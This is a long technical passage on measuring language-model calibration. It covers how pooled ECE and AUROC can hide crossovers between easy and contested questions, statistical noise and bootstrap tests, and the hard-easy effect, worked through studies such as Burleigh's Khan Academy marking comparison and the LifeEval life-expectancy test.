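The pooled ECE is never greater than the mean of the stratum ECEs, because |x + y| is at most |x| + |y| for any numbers. The two are equal only if no stratum is overconfident in a bin where another is underconfident. Xiong and colleagues prove the same result without bins, for confidence on a continuous scale.

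The proof assumes that the strata and the whole test use the same bins. Suppose a model states 60% and 80% equally often and is right 70% of the time at each level. One bin covering both levels gives an ECE of zero, but a separate bin for each level gives 0.10. An evaluator who used wide bins for the strata and narrow ones for the whole test could therefore get a pooled ECE above the mean ECE of the strata.

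A high pooled ECE is more informative than a low one. If a model's pooled ECE is 0.10, its ECE must be at least 0.10 in at least one stratum. If its pooled ECE is zero, its calibration within the strata could be perfect or terrible. But when a test is split into strata, some of the extra error that appears is usually noise, because chance errors cancel less when each bin holds fewer answers.

On the Brier score, the same two models cross over instead. Model A scores 0.10 on easy questions and 0.22 on contested ones, while Model B scores 0.13 and 0.19. Since *e* and *c* both equal 0.03, the formula gives a tie when half of the questions are contested, and both models do score 0.16 overall. Model A benefits from its higher accuracy on easy questions, which ECE doesn't reward.

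Pooling can have the opposite effect on discrimination scores, making them look better than they are in any stratum. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on every easy question and is right 90% of the time, and gives 60% confidence on every contested question and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence never varies within a stratum, so its AUROC (the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) is 0.5 in each. With equal numbers of easy and contested questions, its pooled AUROC is 0.70, because pooling adds pairs in which a right answer to an easy question is compared with a wrong answer to a contested one, and the right answer always has higher confidence in those pairs. The model's confidence separates easy questions from contested ones, but it doesn't indicate which contested answers are wrong.

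Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in how developers train language systems, described in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*. Accuracy is a plain average over examples. Precision is the number of items a system flags correctly divided by the total number it flags, and that total depends on the system's own output. Improving the average score on single examples can therefore lower precision on the whole data set.

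When there is a crossover, with each system leading in a different stratum, such metrics can also give the higher overall score to the system that does worse on most of the data. In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) compare two recommendation systems using scores where higher is better. System B led on 99% of the data (0.350 against 0.339) and System A led on the other 1% (0.695 against 0.418), but System A led overall (0.373 against 0.369).

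Jadidinejad and colleagues present this as Simpson's paradox, but it is a crossover because each system wins one stratum. The mix of strata doesn't fully explain System A's overall lead. With a plain average, the small stratum would have to hold about 4% of the data before System A led (0.011/(0.011 + 0.277)), and it holds only 1%. The likely reason is that the metric scores each user's ranked list as a whole, so the overall score isn't a weighted average of the stratum scores. When Jadidinejad and colleagues averaged the stratum scores using their 99% and 1% shares, System B came out ahead.

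### When to split the data

Patients with kidney stones usually want the success rates for stones of their own size. In some other cases, the combined figure is the right one to use.

The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 that you can't tell from the numbers alone whether to use the combined figure or the separate ones. In their first example, a drug seems to help patients overall but to harm both men and women. The separate figures are right, since it would be ridiculous to give the drug only to patients whose sex the doctor doesn't know. In the second example, the same table describes plants, with two colours replacing treated and untreated patients, and tall and short plants replacing men and women. The combined figure is right here because a plant's colour affects its height, so comparing only plants of equal height would remove part of the difference that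 a grower cares about.

Lindley and Novick avoided the language of causation, which they considered poorly defined. Pearl argues that the two stories differ in their causes and effects. A factor such as sex or stone size is suitable for splitting the data if the treatment doesn't affect it and if it accounts for every misleading link between treatment and outcome. Stone size influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patients' recovery, so the kidney data need splitting. A patient's blood pressure after taking a drug is unsuitable, because the drug may work by lowering it. Pearl calls this test the back-door criterion and considers the paradox resolved.

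Fenton and colleagues disagree, because a factor that nobody recorded could always reverse the result again. They construct a trial of 800 people in which a drug appears to help both men and women, but splitting the data by age as well shows that it does worse than a placebo in all four groups. This is a good reason to distrust data in which doctors or patients chose the treatment. It is less worrying for randomised trials, because random assignment would almost never produce the imbalance in this example, where 320 of the 400 people who took the drug were under 40, compared with 80 of the 400 who didn't.

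Pearl reserves the word "paradox" for cases with a causal story and calls the bare arithmetic a "reversal". Dong, Cai and Zhao think this distinction is reasonable but find it somewhat ad hoc to insist that the paradox must be causal. The ECE example above shows that at least a reversal can occur without a hidden cause, because both models answered the same questions and the contradiction came entirely from how the metric combines errors.

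Giving every model the same questions makes a comparison even fairer than assigning questions at random, because no property of the questions, recorded or not, can favour one model by chance. Evaluators therefore need strata to find out how the models would compare on a different mix of questions, not to make the comparison fair.

By the back-door criterion, those strata should depend on the questions and not on answer length, refusals or stated confidence, which all vary with the model answering. If an evaluator compares two models only on answers with at least 90% confidence, each model's own confidence determines which questions count toward its score. The result may help someone who plans to accept only such answers, but it doesn't show which model is better calibrated on a given kind of question.

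Predicting scores for a new mix also requires an assumption. *Confounding*, an online note about the kidney data, states that a treatment's success must depend on the patient's condition in the same way after the mix of patients changes. Similarly, a buyer who reweights a leaderboard's scores assumes that the contested questions in their own work resemble the leaderboard's. A score on disputed medical recommendations may be a poor guide to performance on disputed points of law.

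Even with the right strata, the best figure depends on what the user wants to know. Model A from the ECE example always states 80% confidence. A company that receives equal numbers of easy and contested questions, and never separates them, can rely on that number because 80% of the answers will be right. A law firm that asks only contested questions would find that 70% of the answers are right, a gap that the model's pooled ECE of zero doesn't show.

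## Do real models trade places, and is it more than noise?

Few studies report calibration for several models separately on clear and disputed questions, so real crossovers are hard to find. One of the best examples comes from marking school mathematics. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) compared the calibration of three small models on cases where human experts agreed and cases where they didn't. One model ranked last when the experts agreed and first when they disagreed.

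### Marking maths at Khan Academy

Khan Academy, an online education provider, gives high-school students a maths problem and then has a chatbot ask them to explain their reasoning. A marker reads the conversation and decides whether the student has shown a particular piece of understanding. Burleigh took 1,200 of these conversations, which covered four problems and required 2,100 yes-or-no decisions. Three experts made each decision independently, and the majority's verdict became the answer key. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on the other 213.

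Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 nano then decided the same cases. Each gave a verdict, then a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that it was correct. Burleigh mainly wanted to know whether a cheap model could do most of the marking and pass doubtful cases to a larger one, so the calibration figures are in an appendix.

These strata avoid the circularity problem because they depend on the experts' votes, not on the models' errors. But they don't measure only contestedness. The experts took longer over the split cases, which suggests that some were simply hard. The split cases are also probably mild compared with a dispute about policy, because Burleigh included only marking criteria on which the experts agreed well overall.

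The first three columns below give the ECE that Burleigh reports. The last column averages the two stratum scores, weighted by each stratum's share of the data (89.9% and 10.1%).

| | Unanimous (1,887) | Split (213) | Pooled (2,100) | Weighted mean of strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.051 | 0.209 | 0.042 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.066 | 0.374 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.073 | 0.103 |

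All three models are much worse on the split cases, but by different amounts. GPT nano goes from last to first, Haiku from first to second, and Gemini from second to a distant last.

The models rank in the same order on unanimous and split cases by discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Haiku has the highest AUROC on both (0.876 on unanimous cases and 0.620 on split ones), followed by GPT nano (0.778 and 0.595) and Gemini (0.720 and 0.512). So better discrimination doesn't explain GPT nano's calibration lead on split cases.

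### What the pooled score hides

Haiku and GPT nano each have a lower pooled ECE than their ECE in either stratum. This is due to the cancellation effect, since both models are mostly underconfident on unanimous cases and overconfident on split ones. Gemini is overconfident in both strata, so its pooled ECE equals the weighted mean of its stratum ECEs.

Which model comes out ahead at this mix depends on how the strata are combined. GPT nano has the lower pooled ECE, 0.073 to Gemini's 0.097, but Gemini has the slightly lower weighted mean, 0.097 to GPT nano's 0.103.

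The crossover formula gives the share of split cases at which GPT nano would take the lead on the weighted means. Gemini leads by *e* = 0.094 − 0.066 = 0.028 on unanimous cases, and GPT nano leads by *c* = 0.374 − 0.180 = 0.194 on split ones:

w* = 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.194) = 0.126

GPT nano therefore passes Gemini once about 13% of the cases are split. In the dataset 10% are split, so replacing 52 unanimous decisions with split ones would have been enough to put GPT nano ahead. On pooled ECE, GPT nano passes Gemini at about 5%, if both models' scores change linearly between 0% and 10% split cases.

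By the same formula, GPT nano overtakes Haiku when 60% of cases are split, because Haiku's lead on unanimous cases (0.043) is larger than GPT nano's lead on split ones (0.029). Few test sets would contain that many split cases.

### Working out the missing accuracies

Burleigh gives each model's mean confidence in each stratum, but accuracy only for the full dataset. The ECE supplies most of the missing information about accuracy in each stratum. It is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and it equals that gap if confidence is too high in every bin or too low in every bin.

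Gemini's mean confidence on split cases is 0.980 and its ECE is 0.374. A model can't be underconfident by that much at 98% confidence, so its accuracy on these cases should be about 0.980 − 0.374 = 0.606. The same subtraction for unanimous cases gives 0.994 − 0.066 = 0.928. Together, these accuracies imply an overall accuracy of 89.5%, the same figure Burleigh reports.

For GPT nano, adding the ECE on unanimous cases and subtracting it on split ones gives accuracies of 91.8% and 58.9%, or 88.5% overall, close to the reported 88.2%. For Haiku, the same calculation gives 96.0% and 62.4%, or 92.6% overall, against a reported 91.7%. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so some of Haiku's bins must err in the other direction. The lowest accuracy on split cases consistent with Haiku's ECE is 62.4%. If that is the actual accuracy, the reported overall figure implies 95.0% on unanimous cases.

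| | Confidence, unanimous | Accuracy, unanimous | Confidence, split | Accuracy, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | about 95% | 83% | about 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99% | about 93% | 98% | about 61% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82% | about 92% | 77% | about 59% |

On split cases the three models are about equally accurate, so their calibration ranking depends almost entirely on how confident they are. GPT nano ranks first because it is the least confident. It is also the least confident on unanimous cases, but there its low confidence hurts its ranking. From unanimous to split cases, its confidence falls by only 5.5 points while its accuracy falls by more than 30. Haiku's confidence falls more, by 7.6 points, but from a higher level.

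GPT nano's first place is therefore a modest achievement. Stating 60% confidence for every verdict would have given it an ECE of about 0.01 on split cases, far better than any real score, but above 0.3 on unanimous cases.

### How far off could the numbers be?

A change of order is weak evidence by itself that models really trade places. If two models were equally well calibrated on everything, which one led in each stratum would be down to chance, and the leaders would differ half the time. With three such models, the order would be the same in both strata only one time in six, because all six orders would be equally likely. Establishing a crossover requires each model's lead to be larger than chance would easily produce.

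The 213 split cases are a sample of all the disputed conversations that Khan Academy might have collected. The standard error measures how much an observed accuracy *a* would typically vary from one sample of *n* cases to another:

Standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 60% accuracy on 213 cases, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. The true accuracy usually lies within about two standard errors of the observed one, so the 95% margin is 6.6 points either way. On the 1,887 unanimous cases, where accuracy is 93%, the margin is only 1.2 points.

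ECE also tends to come out too high in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers ten questions at 80% confidence. We expect it to get eight right, but it will often get seven or nine, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. On average, its ECE is about 0.10, although its true calibration error is zero. With 100 answers, the average falls to about 0.03.

More bins make the problem worse because each one holds fewer answers. The average size of random error, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard errors. For a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy *a*, whose *N* answers fill *K* bins equally, this gives:

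Expected ECE ≈ 0.8 · √(a(1 − a) · K/N)

With five bins, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an average measured calibration error of 0.06 on 213 cases at 60% accuracy, and 0.01 on 1,887 cases at 93% accuracy. A study that compares a small set of disputed cases with a large set of clear ones could therefore find worse calibration in the small set even if the model were perfectly calibrated on both.

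This bias probably has little effect on Burleigh's comparison. It is largest when the true gap in a bin is near zero, because any random error then adds to the ECE. When a model is overconfident by 20 or 30 points, random error makes the gap smaller about as often as it makes it larger. GPT nano also used 36 different confidence values and Gemini only three, so GPT nano probably filled more bins. The bias therefore raises GPT nano's ECE more than Gemini's, and can't explain why GPT nano scored better on the split cases.

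### Testing the leads

The usual way to test a difference in ECE is a *paired bootstrap*. The evaluator draws 213 cases at random, with replacement, from the 213 split cases, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn case, the evaluator uses both models' verdicts and confidences. The evaluator then computes both ECEs, records the difference, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences gives an interval for the true difference. If that interval excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

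Pairing matters because both models are tested on the same cases. If both are overconfident and both get a case wrong, that case raises both ECEs, and most of the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Resampling the cases separately for each model would ignore this shared effect.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses this test for differences in ECE, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lists newer significance tests and confidence intervals for calibration error. Burleigh ran a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, but only to compare each large model alone with a system that combines it with a small model. The Gemini, Claude and GPT combinations all agreed less well with the experts than their large models did, but only the Gemini difference was larger than chance would explain.

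The published averages are enough for a rough test of the ECE differences. On split cases, each model's ECE is close to its mean confidence minus its accuracy, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from accuracy. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference in ECE would be √(0.034² + 0.034²) = 0.048, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.09. The same method gives a margin of about 0.02 for unanimous cases.

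| Comparison | Cases | Lead in ECE | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT nano over Gemini | Split | 0.194 | ±0.09 |
| Haiku over Gemini | Split | 0.165 | ±0.09 |
| GPT nano over Haiku | Split | 0.029 | ±0.09 |
| Haiku over GPT nano | Unanimous | 0.043 | ±0.02 |
| Gemini over GPT nano | Unanimous | 0.028 | ±0.02 |
| Haiku over Gemini | Unanimous | 0.015 | ±0.02 |

GPT nano's lead over Gemini on split cases is twice the margin, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Its lead over Haiku, 0.029, is less than a third of the margin. Pairing would narrow that margin, but probably not by enough. The lead over Haiku would stand out from noise only if the two models gave different verdicts on fewer than about 5% of the split cases, or roughly ten of the 213. Models from different companies are unlikely to agree that often on cases that divided the experts.

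On unanimous cases, though, shared mistakes make the difference between Gemini's and GPT nano's ECE more variable. Gemini is overconfident on these cases and GPT nano is underconfident, so a case that both get wrong raises Gemini's ECE and lowers GPT nano's. Even if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the margin of error would be about 0.025, just under the lead of 0.028.

The crossover between Gemini and GPT nano is probably real, though the evidence for Gemini's lead on unanimous cases is much weaker than the evidence for GPT nano's lead on split cases. The 13% tipping point between them is uncertain, since moving Gemini's lead on unanimous cases to either end of its range shifts it to 5% or 19%. At the dataset's mix of 10% split cases, their weighted means are effectively tied. The data don't show whether GPT nano or Haiku is better calibrated on split cases, so the 60% tipping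 point between those two may not exist.

These margins are somewhat too narrow because 900 of the 1,200 conversations supplied two decisions each, and a conversation that confuses a model about one criterion may well confuse it about the other. A bootstrap that resampled whole conversations would account for this. Resampling can't correct for having only four maths problems, though, and another four might give a different result.

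### A few labels can decide the order

Each label in the split stratum is a majority vote with one expert dissenting. Changing one label moves a model's ECE there by up to 1/213, or about 0.005. If the two models gave different verdicts on that case, one ECE rises and the other falls, so the gap between them changes by twice as much. If the vote had gone the other way in four such cases where GPT nano sided with the majority, Haiku would have come first. This is one reason *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) names the target of agreement next to every ECE it reports, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooled labels can make AI judges look as good as humans when human raters disagree.

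Ordinary trivia questions can have the same problem. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared DeepSeek Flash with Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 questions. DeepSeek had the lower ECE when the models stated their confidence with the answer (0.029 against 0.048), but Sonnet had the lower ECE when each model judged its finished answer in a second step (0.075 against 0.133). DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the study's findings about wrong answers rest on very few cases.

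On 99 questions, one changed label can move an ECE by 0.01, and two could eliminate DeepSeek's lead in stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct. In one case the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly said eight. They didn't check the answers marked as right, so any wrong answers among those were still counted as right and made the models look better than they were.

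### Where else the order changes

Evaluators saw signs of such shifts before today's chatbots existed. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) tested 30 models on a wide range of tasks. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. An accurate model would therefore tend to rank low for calibration on HellaSwag and high on OpenBookQA.

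HELM's result may partly reflect the format of the questions. One model scored 79% on HellaSwag when HELM put each possible ending in a separate prompt, but 30% when it put them all in one prompt. HELM found that the link between accuracy and calibration also depended on such formatting choices. The models it tested are also long out of date.

Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test keeps the format fixed and changes only the difficulty. A model guesses the age at which a person will die, given their sex and current age, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as one minus the best accuracy that any guess could achieve according to official life tables. For each model, they fitted a straight line to show how overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 1 means that each extra 10 points of difficulty adds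 10 points of overconfidence.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally accurate on LifeEval, but their lines are very different:

| | ECE | Mean overconfidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.085 | 5 points | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.098 | 10 points | 0.19 |

GPT-4o has a better overall ECE than Gemini Flash. But if the lines are accurate, its overconfidence is closer to zero only on questions of middling difficulty, where the best possible accuracy is between about 46% and 76%. Gemini Flash's overconfidence is closer to zero on both easier and harder questions. Where the best possible accuracy is 10%, on these lines, overconfidence is 34 points for GPT-4o and 19 for Gemini Flash. So the two models seem to trade places twice, which a simple split into easy and hard questions could miss. The exact crossing points are uncertain because the true relationship may be curved.

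Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE of the eleven models, at 0.025, and its line stays within 5 points of zero at every difficulty level. Another model might be better at a particular level, but not by enough to matter much.

Model rankings change more in a comparison of emotion labels. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked four models 40 times each which emotions a Reddit comment expressed, and compared the spread of their answers with the spread among human annotators. This measures whether the models' answers vary as people's do. It doesn't measure confidence calibration, because no one scored the answers as right or wrong. GPT-5.4-mini ranked second on comments where the annotators fully agreed and last where they fully disagreed, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from last to second.

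Some of that change could be chance. Across all 2,000 comments, the three trailing models were within 0.03 of one another on a 0-to-1 scale, and each of the two extreme groups had only 500 comments. Qwen3-8B led in every group, with an overall score of 0.453 against 0.558 for the runner-up. But Inoshita and colleagues attribute its lead to cautious answers that avoid large errors rather than to a better grasp of how people disagree.

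### Where it holds

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports discrimination for a Gemini model and a Claude model on easier and harder questions from three sets. These are the AUROCs of their stated confidence:

| | Gemini, easy | Claude, easy | Gemini, hard | Claude, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.389 | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.719 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.665 | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.565 |
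| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.697 | 0.898 | 0.622 | 0.694 |

Gemini leads on both easy and hard GPQA questions, and Claude leads on both in MMLU-Pro. The order changes only on MedQA, where Claude leads on easy questions and Gemini leads on hard ones by a negligible 0.008. Gemini's score of 0.389 on the easy questions would mean that its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. A model that gets 80% of the whole set right probably made few mistakes on the easy questions, so that score may be very unreliable. The split between easy and hard also relies on a confidence score taken from each model's own reasoning, so the two models' "easy" questions aren't the same.

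Some gaps between models are wide enough that a change of order seems less likely. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), which measures confidence by the spread of the models' token probabilities, Qwen models had an average ECE of 0.275 and Llama models 0.565. ECE also depended heavily on the question set. A small Qwen model had an ECE of 0.018 on school maths problems, and a Llama model had 0.899 on competition maths. The models with the better average may not lead on every set, but a reversal on one set would have to be large to matter overall.

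Which of two methods for measuring confidence has the lower calibration error (ECE) can also be the same for every model on hard questions but depend on the model on easier ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated with confidence calculated from their token probabilities. On the demanding MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had the higher ECE for every model, by 0.29 to 0.58. On four easier sets, its ECE ranged from 0.32 lower to 0.30 higher.

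All three of Burleigh's models were also less confident, on average, when the experts disagreed, but not all models show this pattern. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) looked for it in six models that judged the politeness of 498 requests, each rated by five people. The correlation between a model's confidence and the spread of the human ratings was never stronger than 0.14 in either direction. The only statistically significant correlations were positive, so those models were slightly more confident where people disagreed more. The size of Khan Academy's crossover is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a question of taste or manners.

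## Why does a model look well calibrated at one difficulty and badly at another?

On cases where Khan Academy's experts disagreed, each model's accuracy was more than 30 points lower than on unanimous cases, but its confidence was less than 8 points lower. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. Because confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, people and models tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, and to look well calibrated somewhere in between.

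### A straight line for confidence

The simplest description of the effect assumes that a model's average confidence on a set of questions rises in a straight line with its accuracy, *a*:

Confidence = m + k · a

Here *k* is the number of points by which confidence rises for each extra point of accuracy, and *m* is the confidence the line gives at zero accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model has *m* = 0 and *k* = 1. A model with *k* = 0 states the same confidence however hard the questions are. Subtracting accuracy gives the overconfidence:

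Overconfidence = m + k · a − a = m − (1 − k) · a

If *k* is below 1, overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises, and it reaches zero at:

a* = m / (1 − k)

The model is overconfident on questions where its accuracy is below a* and underconfident where its accuracy is above a*. If *m* is larger than 1 − *k*, a* is above 100%, so the model is overconfident at every difficulty.

Suppose two invented models are equally accurate and both have *k* = 0.5, but *m* is 0.45 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B:

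| Accuracy | Model A's confidence | Model A's overconfidence | Model B's confidence | Model B's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 75% | −15 |
| 75% | 82.5% | +7.5 | 67.5% | −7.5 |
| 60% | 75% | +15 | 60% | 0 |
| 40% | 65% | +25 | 50% | +10 |

Model A is better calibrated on easy questions and Model B on hard ones, and they tie at 75% accuracy, halfway between their values of a*. Both models' confidence responds equally to difficulty, since *k* is the same for both. But Model A is 15 points more confident at every difficulty, which improves its calibration when most answers are right and worsens it when many are wrong. A test at a single difficulty can't distinguish a model that adjusts its confidence well from one whose usual confidence happens to suit those questions.

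### Varying only the difficulty

Ordinary question sets differ in topic and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. LifeEval, the test in which models guess when a person will die, varies little except difficulty. The difficulty depends on the person's sex and age and on the margin allowed, which ranges from one year to 20. For example, a guess is very likely to be within 20 years for an 80-year-old man but very unlikely to be within one year for a baby boy.

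The score comes from official US life tables, which give the chance *qᵢ* that a person who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Multiplying the survival chances for every year from the current age gives *Sᵢ*, the chance of living to age *i*. For a guess *g* and a margin of *r* years, the probability that the guess is close enough is:

P = Σ Sᵢ · qᵢ, adding over all ages from g − r to g + r

The model's confidence can then be compared with this probability rather than with whether one particular person died when expected, so luck doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

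Averaged over the eleven models, confidence at the one-year margin was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. A line through these two points has slope *k* = (80.5 − 34.2)/(92.0 − 9.6) = 0.56 and intercept *m* = 0.29, so the average model would look calibrated on questions it gets right about 66% of the time.

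That average combines very different models. The hard-easy coefficient below is the slope that Michael and colleagues fitted for each model. It roughly equals 1 − *k* for a model whose guesses are close to the best possible. A coefficient of 0 is ideal, and 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The last column gives the share of answers in which an AI judge found clear use of specific life-table values.

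| | Hard-easy coefficient | ECE | Mean confidence | Used life-table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.053 | 0.031 | 57% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.092 | 0.025 | 53% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.180 | 0.040 | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-o3 | 0.189 | 0.029 | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.192 | 0.098 | 64% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.327 | 0.063 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.604 | 0.085 | 60% | 0% |
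| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.782 | 0.124 | 64% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.185 | 72% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.142 | 60% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.996 | 0.267 | 80% | 0% |

Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, so the large differences in calibration error come almost entirely from differences in confidence. DeepSeek-R1's confidence followed the difficulty almost point for point, while Claude Haiku 3's stayed at around 80% whether the task was easy or nearly impossible.

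The five models marketed as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3 and the two Claude Sonnets) had an average coefficient of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six. But some of them seem to have memorized the life tables, which would let them calculate the right confidence, something they couldn't do for most questions. GPT-o3's coefficient rose to 0.41 when answers that showed signs of this knowledge were excluded, although only 36 answers remained. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a coefficient of 0.18 and only one of its 751 answers clearly showed recall of the tables. However, Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answers showed recall, and an independent judge would make the low counts for Claude models more convincing.

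All eleven models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the table is little help in choosing a model today. It is more useful as evidence that models of similar accuracy can respond very differently to difficulty.

### Models that change places

Claude Haiku 3 has by far the worst ECE in the table, yet it probably beats GPT-4o on the easiest questions. Drawing each model's line from its coefficient and average overconfidence, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives these estimates:

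| Best possible accuracy | Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence | GPT-4o's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | −8 | −16 |
| 77% | +7 | −7 |
| 10% | +73 | +34 |

A model that always gives 80% confidence will look well calibrated whenever its accuracy is close to 80%, so Haiku's good calibration here is not evidence of skill.

The appendix on the other question sets has a clearer crossover, between two much better models. GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy on each of these four sets:

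| | GPT-o3 accuracy | GPT-o3 confidence | GPT-o3 ECE | Gemini accuracy | Gemini confidence | Gemini ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 86% | 83% | 0.04 | 85% | 99% | 0.15 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 97% | 82% | 0.15 | 97% | 98% | 0.01 |
| SAT-EN (reading) | 98% | 76% | 0.22 | 99% | 93% | 0.07 |
| SciQ (science) | 98% | 83% | 0.15 | 98% | 95% | 0.03 |

GPT-o3 gives lower confidence than Gemini. This makes it better calibrated on BoolQ, where about one answer in seven is wrong, but worse calibrated on the three sets where almost every answer is right. GPT-o3's ECE is 0.11 lower than Gemini's on BoolQ, and Gemini's is 0.12 lower on SciQ. These gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error in accuracy, which could change the difference between the models by about 0.03 at most, given 2,503 questions in BoolQ and 995 in SciQ. If the two sets were weighted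 equally, the models' average ECEs would be nearly the same.

Difficulty may not be the only cause. Models were prompted to give one confidence figure on BoolQ, but a probability for every option on the other three sets. Gemini was also more confident on BoolQ than on SciQ despite making many more mistakes on BoolQ, and a straight line with a positive *k* can't produce that result. The line is a fair summary of how models respond to difficulty within one kind of task, but another task's wording and format can shift it.

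### Newer models and harder tests

More recent models still show a large gap on hard questions. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models for short answers with a stated confidence. The question sets included the fact-recall set SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains expert-level questions from many subjects.

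| | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | HLE accuracy | HLE ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 20.5% | 0.456 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 15.1% | 0.792 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 10.1% | 0.680 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 6.9% | 0.732 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 5.3% | 0.814 |

Every model is worse calibrated on HLE. If Gemini was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 99% on SimpleQA and 94% on HLE. So its confidence fell by 4 points while its accuracy fell by 46. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4's confidence fell by 7 points while its accuracy fell by 24. These confidence estimates may be slightly high because Wang and colleagues counted any response without a readable confidence as 100%.

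Gemini is better calibrated than GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA but worse on HLE. Unlike GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, these two models differ greatly in accuracy. Gemini was almost twice as accurate on SimpleQA, which left less room for overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated on both sets, so a change of difficulty doesn't always change the leader. Neither set was easy for any of the five models, so the table shows only the overconfident part of the hard-easy effect.

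The study *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* found a steady rise in calibration error across six question sets. These are averages over five small open models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters:

| Question set | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.110 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 0.215 |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 0.359 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.459 |
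| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.571 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 0.632 |

The researchers calculated these confidences from the models' token probabilities; the models didn't state them. Each confidence is 1/(1 + H), where H is the average entropy of those probabilities, so an entropy of 0.25 becomes a confidence of 0.8. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probabilities spread out. The formula ranks answers by certainty, but a confidence of 0.8 needn't mean that the model is right 80% of the time. A different formula would give different ECEs, perhaps much lower ones on the hard sets. The share of answers that were wrong despite below-median entropy doesn't depend on the formula's scale, and it also rose, from 3% on GSM8K to 31% on AIME 2025. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools such as web search, the average ECE for six models was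 0.790, and even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.745.

*Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports that models answering Brazilian university entrance exams were well calibrated, with over 90% of their high-confidence answers correct, and that they were less certain on questions they considered harder. These results don't rule out the hard-easy effect, which appears whenever *k* is below 1. A model with *k* = 0.5 also becomes less certain as questions get harder, and high accuracy on confident answers is easy to achieve on an exam where most answers are right.

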